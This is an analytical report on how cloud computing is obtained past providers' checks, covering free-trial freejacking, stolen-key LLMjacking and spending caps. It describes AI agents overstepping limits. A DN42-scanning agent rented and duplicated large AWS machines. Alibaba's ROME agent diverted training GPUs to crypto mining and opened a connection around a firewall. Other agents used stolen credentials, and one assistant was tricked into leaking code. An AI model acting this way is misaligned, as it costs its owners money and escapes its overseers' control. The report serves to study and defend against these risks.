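| AWS | $100, and up to $100 more for trying out particular services | 6 months | Use services that would consume the whole credit immediately |
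| Google Cloud | $300 | 90 days | Add GPUs to rented servers, ask for higher quotas or mine cryptocurrency |
| Azure | $200 | 30 days | Spend more than the credit without removing the spending limit |

A customer who took all three would have $700. At 5 cents per vCPU per hour, that pays for about 19 vCPUs for a month.

Quotas slow this spending. Google Cloud's trial terms from January 2025 allowed customers to use eight processor cores at once. If that limit still applies and a core costs the same 5 cents an hour, a customer running all eight constantly would take 31 days to spend the $300. At the same price, an AWS customer constantly running the default quota of 5 vCPUs would take 33 days to spend $200.

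These trials are a poor way to get computing for AI. Google's credit can't pay for calls to Gemini through AI Studio, its site for developers, or for other companies' models that Google hosts. In *$300 Free Trial is useless without GPU Quota*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes signing up to test one language model on one GPU and finding a GPU quota of zero. The user asked for a quota of one and was still waiting at the weekend while the 90-day trial ran down. A customer who upgrades to a paid account can add GPUs, subject to quotas, and keeps any remaining credit until the 90 days end.

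### Noticing a bad account later

Providers publish little about how they detect fraud once an account is open, presumably because the details would help fraudsters evade detection. Google bans mining during the trial and warns that it may limit access to some products to prevent abuse. Mining is a natural thing to look for because it keeps processors busy day and night, and trial customers rarely have an honest reason to do it.

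Payment trouble is another sign. Under a 2024 version of Google Cloud's trial rules, an invalid card during a trial could lead to suspension, and one of Parks's providers suspended him over unpaid bills and fraud. Providers also question customers about unusual use, as they did with Parks. A leaked key is harder to deal with because the account is genuine and its owner pays the bills. The provider has to notice that somebody else is using the account, or find the key where it was leaked.

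An AI agent might show none of these signs. If it runs a language model on rented machines and pays on time, it looks much like any other customer with an AI product. Fraud teams look for customers who won't pay and for a few kinds of work, such as cryptocurrency mining, that such customers usually do.

AWS, Google and Microsoft don't appear to publish how many accounts they suspend for fraud or how much fraud costs them. The best figures on mass account creation come from security companies that studied PurpleUrchin from outside.

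### More than 130,000 accounts

Sysdig, one of these companies, made the campaign public in October 2022. *The discovery of a massive cryptomining operation leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) calls it "freejacking", meaning the abuse of computing that providers give away in free trials. The group mostly used services that automatically build and test software whenever a programmer changes it. These services have to run whatever code their customers supply, and many give away some running time to attract programmers.

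Tech Newsday's *Hackers exploit GitHub, Heroku and Buddy services to mine crypto* (2022) reports that Sysdig found the group had about 2,000 accounts at Heroku, which hosts customers' applications, and 900 at Buddy.works, which builds and tests software. The group rotated the accounts and used them to run more than a million small jobs a day.

The campaign turned out to be much bigger, according to *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, published in January 2023 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 analysed more than 250 GB of data, including access logs and the containers (packaged programs) that the group had used, and traced the activity back to August 2019. It counted more than 130,000 accounts across several providers, including 100,723 at Heroku. That is about fifty times as many Heroku accounts as Sysdig had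 found, although Unit 42 counted accounts opened over a long period and many had probably stopped working.

At its peak in November 2022, the group's software automatically opened three to five accounts a minute at GitHub, where programmers store and share code. That rate would have produced 4,320 to 7,200 accounts a day. The group probably didn't keep this up for long, because Unit 42's total leaves only about 30,000 accounts for GitHub and all other providers except Heroku. At the peak rate, the software could have opened that many within about a week.

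Unit 42 also found unpaid bills, and concluded that the group had opened some accounts with fake or stolen card details. In this tactic, which Unit 42 calls "Play and Run", the group used the computing until the time or money ran out, then left without paying. One of the largest unpaid balances Unit 42 found was $190, but it suspected that the group owed much more on accounts that Unit 42 couldn't see.

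Unit 42 didn't evaluate how well the mining worked or give a total for the providers' losses, and it warns that its count of GitHub accounts is incomplete. TechCabal's *How a South African hacker group stole millions in resources* (2023) estimates the losses by assuming that the accounts ran up an average of $100 each, which would come to $13 million for 130,000 accounts. This is probably far too high. If $190 was one of the largest balances, few accounts are likely to have owed as much as $100, and an account on a free plan might have owed nothing.

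### Large reach, small earnings

Parks got more computing by raising the limit on each account, and Automated Libra by opening more accounts. Sysdig estimated that each free GitHub account cost GitHub $15 a month, and that free accounts at Heroku, Buddy.works and other providers cost between $7 and $10, according to *Purpleurchin Cryptocurrency Miners Scouring free GitHub, Heroku accounts*, a thread on the MalwareTips forum. At those rates, the 2,900 accounts that Sysdig found at Heroku and Buddy.works could use about $20,000 to $29,000 of computing a month. If all 100,723 Heroku accounts that Unit 42 counted had worked at the same time, they could have used about $705,000 to $1 million a month, more than any provider would give a new customer on a single account.

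The group can't have earned much from it, though. Sysdig calculated that the group's mining would cost a provider more than $100,000 for each Monero, a coin then worth $146. At that rate, the 2,900 accounts would have earned at most $42 a month, and all 100,723 Heroku accounts together less than $1,500.

These estimates come from Sysdig, which sells protection against such attacks, so its figure for providers' costs may be too high. The group also mined and traded other coins. Even so, PurpleUrchin made far less than Parks for each dollar of computing used, about a seventh of one cent by Sysdig's estimate, compared with about 28 cents for Parks.

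Much of the difference comes from the machines. Parks could mine Ether on GPUs. PurpleUrchin had small shares of ordinary processors, which are bad at mining most coins, and could use each one only until the free allowance ran out. Google's current free allowance for building software, for example, is 2,500 minutes a month on a machine with two vCPUs, so running one such machine all month would take 18 accounts.

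The operation earned so little that the researchers doubted its purpose was to make money. According to Tech Newsday, they also considered whether it was an early experiment or an attempt to control more than half of a small cryptocurrency's mining power, which would let the group tamper with that currency's records.

The campaign continued despite low earnings because the providers were paying for the computing. The group only had to supply its own servers and time, and once the software worked, another thousand accounts cost it very little. A tiny limit on a free plan makes each account worth little, but it doesn't restrict how many accounts someone can open.

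### Work that is hard to split

Mining is almost ideal for this kind of scheme because each machine makes guesses on its own and needs to report only its few successful guesses. If a provider closes one account out of a hundred, the group loses 1% of its output until it opens another. Unit 42 describes an operation built so that parts could fail and be replaced without disturbing the rest.

Training a large AI model is very different. In the usual method, each GPU works on its own share of the training data, then they all combine their corrections to the model before taking the next step. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the correction to each takes two bytes. Every step produces 140 GB of corrections for the GPUs to exchange. Sending that much takes about a third of a second over a link that carries 400 GB a second, like those between GPUs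 in one machine, but almost 19 minutes over a one-gigabit internet connection between two accounts. Training methods that exchange corrections less often would reduce the delay, but a hundred scattered machines still wouldn't be as good as one cluster.

AWS also makes it harder to connect machines spread across accounts. It keeps resources in different projects apart by default, and its private links between projects work only if the projects have the same owner. Machines in accounts opened under a hundred false names would have to communicate over the public internet.

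Losing an account also does more damage to a training run than to mining. If each of 100 accounts has an independent 1% chance of being closed on a given day, the chance that all of them survive the day is about 37%. Miners would hardly notice the closures, but a training run that needs all 100 accounts would stop on most days, and somebody would have to replace the lost accounts and restart from the last saved copy.

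Quotas can't be pooled across accounts. Thirty-nine AWS accounts with quotas of 5 vCPUs each have a total of 195, but none of them can rent the 192-vCPU machine with eight B200 GPUs. The total-reach formula adds up dollars, so it overstates what a buyer with many small accounts can do when the work needs one large machine.

A lot of AI work can be split across accounts. An agent could run a copy of a small model on each account and give each copy a different task. It could also spread its calls to a hosted model over many accounts and lose almost nothing, because the seller has already linked the GPUs and every account reaches the same model, however few calls it makes. Checks on new accounts therefore matter more for an agent that buys calls than for one that wants to train a large model.

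### Heroku gives up on free plans

In August 2022, Heroku announced that it would end its free plans because its staff were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse. It also decided to delete inactive accounts. The free plans for running applications and storing data ended on 28 November, and customers who didn't upgrade risked losing their applications or data, according to Heroku (2022).

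Heroku didn't name PurpleUrchin, which Sysdig made public two months after the announcement. But according to Unit 42's data, the group had been opening Heroku accounts since at least November 2021, so it was very likely part of the problem.

Dan Benjamin, the head of the security company Dig Security, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Freejacking Campaign By PurpleUrchin Bypasses Captchas* that "freejacking" can look like a victimless crime, but he worried that similar attacks might spread to companies that pay for cloud services. At Heroku, the people who suffered were users of free plans. More than 20,000 people with diabetes, or parents of children with diabetes, used Heroku to run Nightscout, an application for tracking blood glucose and insulin doses remotely. Most of their applications were on free plans, according to Heroku.

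Heroku softened the change by announcing cheaper plans in September, as it later recalled, and by offering a year of monthly credits to open-source projects that applied and qualified. But a parent who had set up Nightscout once and left it running still had to choose a plan and enter a card number, or move the application elsewhere.

A small fee is still a sensible defence, because it costs a freejacker far more than it costs anyone else. At $5 a month per account, a family with one application would pay $60 a year, while a group with 100,000 accounts would owe $500,000 a month for mining that earns less than $1,500. The provider must collect the money in advance, since a group using fake cards could leave a later bill unpaid. Stolen cards that still work would get through until their owners noticed.

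AWS, by contrast, has dropped the card requirement for most new customers. If 10,000 fake customers got through its sign-up, they could use between $1 million and $2 million of free credit, depending on how many earned the second $100. AWS presumably expects to catch most of them, or to win enough real customers to cover the credit lost to the rest.

A fee wouldn't deter a self-funded agent with useful work to do. A $5 monthly fee makes freejacking unprofitable because each account earns only about a cent, but an agent that earns $20 from the same account would pay the fee and open another.

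## An agent on its owner's account: the DN42 bill

Checks on new customers don't restrain an agent whose owner gives it the credentials to an existing account. In May 2026, a user called JertLinc gave an agent full access to an AWS account and asked it to index a hobbyist network called DN42. The agent ran for about a day and left its operator with a bill of $6,531.30.

### A scan that needed a $5 server

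DN42 (Decentralized Network 42) is a practice version of the internet's backbone. Its members link their machines over VPNs (private connections that run across the ordinary internet) and experiment with the technology that large networks use to find routes to each other. Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026) tells the story from the members' side, with chat logs.

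On 9 May the agent posted on the site where DN42 keeps its registry, asking an administrator to sign it up. It said that its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories, and that it had to finish by the following week, when its AWS key would expire. The members told it to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission. One thought the talk of deadlines and AWS sounded like a scam. Others worried about the index because it would mean port scanning (probing each machine to see which services it offers). Scans are fairly common on DN42, though, and many members don't mind them.

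The agent apparently needed its owner's permission to add an entry to a hobbyists' registry, but it could rent servers without asking anyone.

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that the agent chose five m8g.12xlarge machines, each with 48 vCPUs and a 22.5-gigabit-per-second network connection. It added load balancers, which share traffic among servers, and some Lambda functions. It planned to scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity". One machine's connection could have carried that much, so the other four were spare. The agent had described the set-up in a CloudFormation template, a file from which AWS builds a group of resources. It then applied the template repeatedly, and AWS built duplicates.

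DN42 members estimated that the job would have fitted on a $5-a-month server. More machines would hardly have helped, because scanning the addresses that members use is a small job, and no number of machines could blindly scan the whole private address block. Lan Tian includes a calculation for scanning that block, fd00::/8, which contains 2^120 addresses. At 20 gigabits per second, the agent could have sent about 30 million small probes a second, and trying every address once would have taken more than a billion trillion years.

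Some members played along with the agent, trying to confuse it and make it waste outgoing AWS traffic at its owner's expense. The operator shut it down after 24 hours. According to InfoQ, the operator noticed the problem when AWS charged the card. AWS later agreed to accept $1,894. "Bankrupted" in Lan Tian's title is probably a joke, since the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". The members banned the agent and decided that only real people could take part.

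### Where $6,531 could have come from

The five machines had 240 vCPUs in total. At the 5 cents per vCPU per hour used in earlier examples, they would have cost $12 an hour, or $288 for the day, which is less than 5% of the bill. Even at twice that price, they would account for less than 9%.

The duplicates explain some of the rest. For machines alone to account for the bill, the agent would have needed about 113 running for the full 24 hours, or nearly 23 copies of the original five. It would have needed more if it added them gradually, because the later ones would have run for only part of the day.

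Traffic could explain the rest more easily. Cloud providers usually charge for data that leaves their network. If AWS charged 5 cents per gigabyte, a scan at 20 gigabits per second would have cost $450 an hour, and about 14 hours of scanning would account for everything on the bill except the first five machines. There is no evidence that the agent reached that speed, and it couldn't have sustained it all day at that price, because the traffic alone would have cost $10,800, more than the whole bill. The bill was probably a mixture of duplicate machines and traffic, with a little for the load balancers and Lambda functions.

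AWS limits a new account to 5 vCPUs in each region by default, which is too few to run even one of these machines in any region, since each needed 48. The operator must therefore have had a quota of at least 48 vCPUs in some region, and at least 240 if all five machines ran in the same one. The account may have been old enough to start with a higher quota, AWS may have raised the quota as the operator used more, or the agent, which had full access, may have requested an increase.

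If the quota was 1,152 vCPUs, the older default that AWS's FAQ still lists, the agent could have run 24 of the machines at once in one region. Those machines would have cost at most $1,382 a day, about a fifth of the bill, so most of the money would have gone on machines in other regions or on something other than machines.

A quota of 5 vCPUs in a single region would have limited the agent's spending on servers to $6 a day. That would still have been plenty for the scan, by the members' estimate.

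### What a day's delay costs

AWS had a record of the machines almost immediately, because its activity log, CloudTrail, records each launch within minutes. But the cost can take up to 24 hours to appear in the billing data, as InfoQ explains. AWS refreshes the figures behind its budget alerts every 8 to 12 hours, so even newly refreshed figures can leave out the most recent use.

The agent spent an average of about $272 an hour. The table shows what it would have spent at that rate before a limit took effect.

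| Enforcement delay | Overshoot |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $45 |
| 8 hours | $2,177 |
| 12 hours | $3,266 |
| 24 hours | $6,531 |

If the operator had set a $100 cap, the agent would have reached it after 22 minutes at its average rate of spending. If the cap had then taken ten minutes to stop the spending, the total would have been about $145. With a 24-hour delay, it would have been about $6,631.

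The real rate probably wasn't steady, because the agent kept adding machines as it duplicated its set-up. If the rate rose evenly from zero, the first 12 hours cost about $1,630 and the last 12 about $4,900, so stopping the agent halfway would have saved three-quarters of the money. The agent would have taken three hours to spend $100, and a ten-minute delay at that point would have added only about $12.

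### $50,000 in under an hour

Another agent spent far more before anyone could have read a bill. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, reported the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and Pogorelec (2026) took a headline from it, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. Churchill (2026) gives the fullest retelling in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. Churchill's firm, Workloft Labs, runs its own agents unattended for days at a time.

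A global financial-services company had set the agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent found a corrupted null value (a field that should have been marked as empty), and its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making paid calls each time. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions, because the company had given it write as well as read access to its billing databases.

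Mandiant's client is anonymous, so outsiders can't check the story the way they can check Lan Tian's chat logs. The figures are at least plausible, since they work out to at most about $3.33 a call and more than four calls a second.

They also imply spending of at least $833 a minute, about three times what the DN42 agent spent in an hour. A cap that took ten minutes to act would have let through more than $8,300. Billing data that arrived the next day would have been too late to stop the agent, which had finished spending by then.

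A standard rate limit would have slowed this agent considerably. A customer running GPT-6.1 Sol at the full rate in OpenAI's highest published tier would spend about $6,720 an hour, assuming the same mix of tokens as earlier. The financial company must have had higher limits, or used a more expensive model or service.

Churchill wants a program to check the agent's budget before each paid call and refuse any call that would exceed it. This is the broker's pre-trade check applied to computing. It is a little harder here because the price of a call to a model depends on how much the model writes, which nobody knows in advance. The program could set aside the most that each call could cost, then release whatever the call didn't use. If the budget is $100 and each call could cost up to $5, the program would allow no more than 20 calls at once, and the agent could never spend more than $100. The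 program would sometimes refuse a call that the budget could have covered, just as a broker sometimes blocks an order that would never have traded.

Churchill also thinks an agent should stop and ask a person when it meets an error it can't resolve. Stopping at every error would be a nuisance, since many go away on a second try, but a limit of five attempts on each record would have cost about $17 here. Churchill is right that no amount of testing against attackers would have revealed the fault, because there was no attacker, but ordinary testing with a few damaged records might well have revealed it.

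### Which limits would have stopped them

| Limit | Who had to act | DN42 agent | Accounting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Owner | Could have blocked large machines | Could have protected the transactions, but not stopped the calls |
| Low quota or rate limit | Provider, or an owner who asked for one | Would have refused the first machine | Would have slowed the spending |
| Alert on launches or calls | Owner, who also had to respond | Could have arrived within minutes | Would probably have come too late to save most of the money |
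| Provider's hard cap | Provider had to offer it and owner to turn it on | AWS had no general one in May 2026 | Would have stopped it after some overshoot |
| Budget check before each paid call | Owner | Wouldn't have counted the cost of machines already running | Would have stopped it at the budget |

Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends blocking expensive machine types in the account the agent uses, reasoning that an agent limited to small machines "caps its own damage". The block would have prevented all five DN42 machines, but it doesn't limit how many small ones an agent can start. At the same price per vCPU, 120 machines with 2 vCPUs each cost as much as five with 48, and an agent that keeps reapplying a template could easily start 120. The block therefore needs a low quota alongside it.

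It also takes some work to set up. AWS applies such blocks to the member accounts of an organisation, so a hobbyist with one account would have to create an organisation and a second account before giving the agent access. Someone who gives an agent full access for a $5 job is unlikely to do that.

Schmidt's second recommendation is an alert whenever a large machine launches, based on the fast activity log instead of the slow billing data. InfoQ also suggests alerts for new CloudFormation stacks, which would have caught each of the duplicates. But a launch alert, like a budget alert, doesn't stop any spending. If the DN42 operator had read it eight hours later, the agent could have spent nearly $2,200 by then. An owner who can't watch for alerts could have a program stop the machines when one arrives, provided the agent can't switch the program off.

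InfoQ argues that existing controls would have blocked the requests behind both the DN42 bill and a $14,000 bill for unauthorized use of Bedrock. Permissions would have done so, but the alerts it cites would have worked only if somebody had acted on them.

The DN42 operator had one limit in place, the expiry date on the AWS key. Once the key expired, the agent could not have launched anything else, but machines already running would have kept running. At the average rate, they would have cost about $45,700 over a week. The deadline may even have increased the bill by giving the agent a reason to choose speed over cost.

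Permissions also still hold when somebody misleads the agent. Pogorelec describes a test in which Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. The assistant copied the company's private code to a GitHub account that the testers controlled, and the company's systems allowed it because GitHub was on the approved list. The DN42 members who tried to waste the agent's traffic had a similar opportunity. An owner who lets an agent take messages from strangers should assume that the strangers can influence how it spends the money.

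Most of these limits depended on the owner. The exception was AWS's low starting quota, but by May the operator's account had a higher one.

### Who paid in the end

AWS accepted $1,894 and gave up the other $4,637, or 71% of the bill. The operator paid for roughly seven hours of the agent's average spending, about what the bill would have been if somebody had stopped the agent that morning instead of the next day. AWS lost less than $4,637 because its prices include some profit.

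The agent had already used $6,531 worth of computing before the reduction, and its owner paid 29% of that. Refunds like this protect owners from some of the cost of a runaway agent, but they come too late to limit how much computing the agent uses.

Owners can't plan on refunds. AWS negotiated the DN42 refund after the charges were incurred, and Churchill mentions no refund for the financial company. If providers always forgave most of a runaway bill, some owners would take less care over spending limits. The DN42 operator still had good reason to take care, since $1,894 would have paid for more than 31 years of the $5-a-month server.

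The spend limits that AWS announced four months later could shift more of the loss to AWS. If AWS absorbs charges above the limit, as its description suggests, an operator who had set the minimum limit of $20 would have paid $20, and AWS would have absorbed about $6,511. That seems better than negotiating a refund, because only AWS can shorten the delay in its billing system.

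## Computing used without a purchase: Alibaba's ROME agent and stolen accounts

The DN42 agent bought its servers, so AWS could check each launch against a quota and bill for it. ROME, a coding agent that a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba was training, mined cryptocurrency without a purchase by using GPUs the team had already allocated to the training. Thieves who use stolen cloud keys run up charges in the victim's name, so the provider applies the victim's limits and skips the checks it would make on a new customer.

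### Mining on the training machines

ROME is an open-source model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active at any time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). Its developers trained it partly through reinforcement learning: ROME attempted coding tasks, each attempt was scored, and training made high-scoring behaviour more likely. ROME worked on these tasks in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a program away from other systems.

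*Let It Flow* (2025), the ROME team's own paper, describes the incident. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular times over several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and saw that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code. The team found in the logs that ROME had started this traffic itself.

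ROME had diverted some of the GPUs to mining. It had also opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside address, which could have let outsiders get around the firewall. Neither action was requested in its tasks or needed to complete them.

The team calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of how it trained the agent to use tools. The Block suggests that ROME decided more computing and money would help it complete its tasks. The team's account of the incident doesn't support that. The team doesn't quote any reasoning by the agent about mining, or say how much GPU time ROME used or whether it earned any coins.

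Afterwards, the team sorted the unsafe behaviour in its logs into three groups: harmful actions, breaches of rules or boundaries, and behaviour that hid what the agent was doing. It then built practice tasks with hidden temptations, such as a code-editing job in which changing a protected system file looks like a shortcut. It paired these with examples of an agent doing the work safely, for use in later training. The team's description of this training gives its aim but no measurement of how well it worked. The researchers also tightened the restrictions on the agent, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

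A spending limit would not have helped. Suppose a team rents 100 GPUs for a 30-day training run at $3 per GPU per hour, which costs $216,000. If an agent spends 5% of the GPU time on mining, the bill for those 30 days is still $216,000. The run takes about a day and a half longer, which adds roughly $11,400, and the team could easily mistake that for an ordinary delay. A machine quota wouldn't help either, because the agent hasn't started any new machines.

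An agent that only diverts machines can't take more computing than its owner has allocated to it. To detect misuse within that limit, the owner has to monitor what the machines are doing, as Alibaba Cloud did when its firewall flagged the traffic. If ROME had used the GPUs for something that needed no unusual connections, such as running another model, the firewall might not have flagged it.

### A $14,000 day

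Thieves took AWS keys from one of a three-person agency's rented servers and used them to call Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock, running up a $14,000 bill in a single day. The agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. InfoQ attributes the story to Tobias Schmidt, the consultant who also gave advice after the DN42 bill.

The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot that used Haiku, a Claude model, and expected to pay less than $100. It used existing keys with full access to Bedrock. In 2025 AWS had also stopped requiring customers to turn on each model before using it, so the keys worked for every model.

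Keys limited to Haiku would have been less useful to the thieves, and the theft would probably have cost the agency less. The same traffic would have cost $700 if Haiku were priced at a twentieth of the models the thieves used, which is the price ratio between GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol.

The thieves spent an average of $583 an hour. Because AWS's billing data can be a day late, the agency learned of the theft from its credit card. InfoQ doesn't give the account's quotas, but they evidently let a customer that normally spent 50 cents a day spend more than a thousand times that in an hour.

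Three developers in Mexico fared even worse with Google in February 2026, according to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. They said that somebody used their key for two days and raised their monthly bill from $180 to $82,000, and that Google hadn't offered them a reduction.

### Inheriting the victim's record

When someone sends a request to a hosted model, the service checks the credentials, finds the account they belong to, and looks up that account's permissions and remaining quota, as Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*. It then records the use against the same account. None of these steps establishes who sent the request, so a thief with stolen credentials gets the victim's limits.

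The victim may have spent years earning those limits. A new Anthropic customer typically starts with a monthly limit of $500, while somebody who steals a key from a customer in the Scale tier can spend up to $200,000 if the customer hasn't set a lower limit. If the provider bills for usage afterwards, the thief also uses the victim's credit, because the provider believes it is lending to a customer with a good payment record and sends that customer the bill.

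A thief's spending can raise an account's limit. Tom's Hardware describes a Google customer named Davies who went to bed with a $10 budget alert in place. By the time an alert arrived the next morning, Google had charged A$10,000 to Davies's card, and another A$15,000 came through while Davies was talking to Google's support staff. The account had started in Tier 2, with a limit of $2,000, around a tenth of the final bill. When its spending passed $1,000 during the theft, Google automatically moved it to the next tier, where limits run from $20,000 to $100,000.

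Google's 30-day wait for that tier slows down a fraudster who opens a new account, but it doesn't protect the owner of an old one. Even if the owner hardly uses the account, it is already old enough, and the thief's spending meets the spending condition. PPC Land reports that Google made tier upgrades immediate in the same overhaul that introduced its Gemini spending caps.

Stolen access to rented machines is less dependable. A victim who has never asked AWS for GPUs probably has a GPU quota of zero, which would also prevent a thief from starting a GPU machine on the account. In a break-in that Sysdig studied in November 2025, the intruder called hosted models at the victim's expense and also started a GPU machine costing about €30 an hour. The machine ran for five minutes, which cost about €2.50. cloudmagazin (2026) says AWS ended it because of capacity limits, but there may have been another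 reason, since AWS normally refuses a launch when it has no machine free.

Thieves can also profit more easily from hosted models than from mining cryptocurrency. A miner has to set up machines, keep them running unnoticed and sell the coins, whereas calls to a good model are already valuable and other people will pay for them immediately.

### How large the trade is

Sysdig named this kind of theft LLMjacking in 2024. It recorded more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock in such attacks on 11 July 2024, according to CyberInsider, and estimated that they could cost a victim over $100,000 a day. By February 2026, *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) was describing an "industrialized cybercrime marketplace".

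Pillar Security, another security company, measured attempts with honeypots, decoy systems that exist only to attract attackers. Techzine reports that the honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. The figure shows how hard attackers are looking but not how often they succeed, and a single attacker with a scanning program can account for thousands of sessions.

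The best evidence of actual losses is in Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, which draws on companies that Mandiant helped after break-ins in 2026. Thieves charged more than $100,000 in a day to some victims, and at some the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves, according to Muncaster (2026) in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. One group of attackers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second. Sugue (2026) notes in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that in several cases the victim had never turned on the AI services that the attackers used.

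Thieves sell the access through gateways that pass customers' requests to stolen accounts. One gateway offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while running up almost $1 million in charges for a single victim. It would have needed more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions at that price to cover those charges.

Losses of $100,000 a day are possible on an ordinary business account, since one in OpenAI's Grow tier can use up its $200,000 monthly limit in about 30 hours. The victims who lost $1 million must have had higher limits, several accounts, or no monthly limit.

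Nobody seems to have a reliable total for the trade. Mandiant mostly hears from companies whose losses are big enough to justify hiring it, and small victims like the agency may only complain to their provider. All three security companies also sell protection against these attacks.

Hou and colleagues studied software that turns free access to chatbots and coding tools into a service other programs can call. They searched code on GitHub and found 513 such projects drawing on 64 AI services, with 93% of the projects dating from 2026. Most of this doesn't involve stolen accounts, but 58 of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read prohibit at least one of the practices involved. The projects connect to the services in 1,588 different ways, and about a fifth of these can select or switch between accounts, which lets one person use several times the free allowance while each account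 stays within its own limit. The count covers only public code, and the researchers didn't measure how much computing the projects used.

People seem to have been behind the thefts that Mandiant and Sysdig describe, but AI agents can also use other people's credentials. The Codex session that spent $453 used a key it found in its owner's files. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous agent. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the intrusion was later traced to OpenAI models that had used stolen credentials among other methods.

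### Limits that work on a thief

What a thief can take from one account depends on its limits and on how quickly somebody notices:

computing taken = the smaller of (what the account's limits allow) and (rate of use × time until somebody cuts off access)

A hard cap works here because the provider enforces it no matter who is using the key. If the agency had set a $100 cap on Bedrock, the thieves would have reached it in about ten minutes. If AWS had then taken another ten minutes to enforce the cap, the bill would have been just under $200 instead of $14,000. AWS didn't announce budgets that can block Bedrock until months later.

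Charges may still exceed the cap. In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports setting a €600 monthly limit and being charged for €1,006.55 of use in May 2026. A spike of €409.29 at the end of the month explains the whole excess, so the account must have been just below its limit when the spike began. If the cap took ten minutes to act, as Google says it should, the thief was spending about €40 a minute, but it may equally have taken longer. The cap probably still saved the user money, since the theft in Davies's case cost far more.

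A cap works against a thief only if the thief cannot lift it. In the break-in that Sysdig studied, the intruder used a stolen key to gain full administrator access in eight minutes, and an administrator can usually remove any limit the customer has set. A quota set by the provider is harder to lift, because the thief has to ask the provider to raise it. But it protects less if software grants the request, or if the limit rises with use, as Davies's did. Providers could fix this by asking the owner to approve an increase through a separate login, at least when spending has suddenly jumped.

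Brokers' limits also apply to an account, not to the person using it. If somebody steals a client's password, the broker's pre-trade check still lets through orders that fit within the client's credit limit. A client with a $1 million limit could end up with $1 million of positions it never ordered. The market access rule separately requires brokers to restrict their systems to approved people and accounts, but a thief with the right password looks like an approved person. The client can at least sell the unwanted shares. It is also harder for the thief to benefit, because the shares stay in the client's account, whereas a stolen model call is useful as soon as the answer arrives.

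ROME's mining is closer to an employee making private bets with the firm's money. The broker has no reason to stop bets that fit within the firm's credit limit, so the firm has to notice them itself.

Theft is easiest to notice on an account that normally spends little. An alarm set at ten times the agency's usual spending would have gone off at $5 a day, which the thieves passed in about half a minute. The alarm would have had to count calls in AWS's activity log instead of waiting for billing data. InfoQ also recommends monitoring Bedrock separately from the rest of the bill, so that a jump in model use stands out.

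Heavy users have a harder time noticing theft. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks (METR, 2026). That is about $28,600 a day, twice what the agency lost, but METR often runs large experiments and was used to seeing floods of error messages. If an organisation normally uses $50,000 worth of models a day, a theft of that size raises its use by 57%, which could be mistaken for a busy week.

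A model developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to reveal the theft. METR says this meant there was "no natural token spend ceiling", and at the time it couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key. It has since added spending alerts where it can and monitoring for unusual use of its keys, and it has shortened the life of its credentials. A copied key now works for less time, but an intruder who still has access to the server can copy the next one, and METR's attackers had set up a way to get back in.

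Providers also look for unusual use, as they do for fraud on new accounts, and can suspend a project without waiting for its owner to act. In *Urgent Request for Remediation and Compensation Plan*, a post on Google's forum, a user quotes Google's notice suspending a project over activity that looked like hijacking. The suspension came after the charges, and the user asked Google when the charges had occurred and which credentials the thief had used.

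## Agents that obtain and pay for their own computing

Stolen computing usually lasts until the victim notices the bill. An agent that pays for its own computing has no victim, and its sellers are paid, but it has to earn the money, find sellers that will deal with it, and keep its accounts open. Researchers have tested some of these steps separately, but there doesn't seem to be good evidence yet of an agent managing all of them for long.

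### Can agents buy machines and move onto them?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a benchmark called RepliBench to measure the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Its tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing from a cloud provider.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives success rates for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time.

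The top models did best at obtaining money and compute. They had more trouble copying themselves onto a machine and keeping their access to it. Sign-up checks, quotas and spending limits all apply at the stage where the models were strongest, which is a problem for anyone relying on them.

The tasks are much easier than obtaining computing in the real world, however. AISI found the skills improving "only in controlled, simplified environments", and thought models were unlikely to succeed outside them. A real agent would also have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of success at each of four steps, it would complete all four only 13% of the time.

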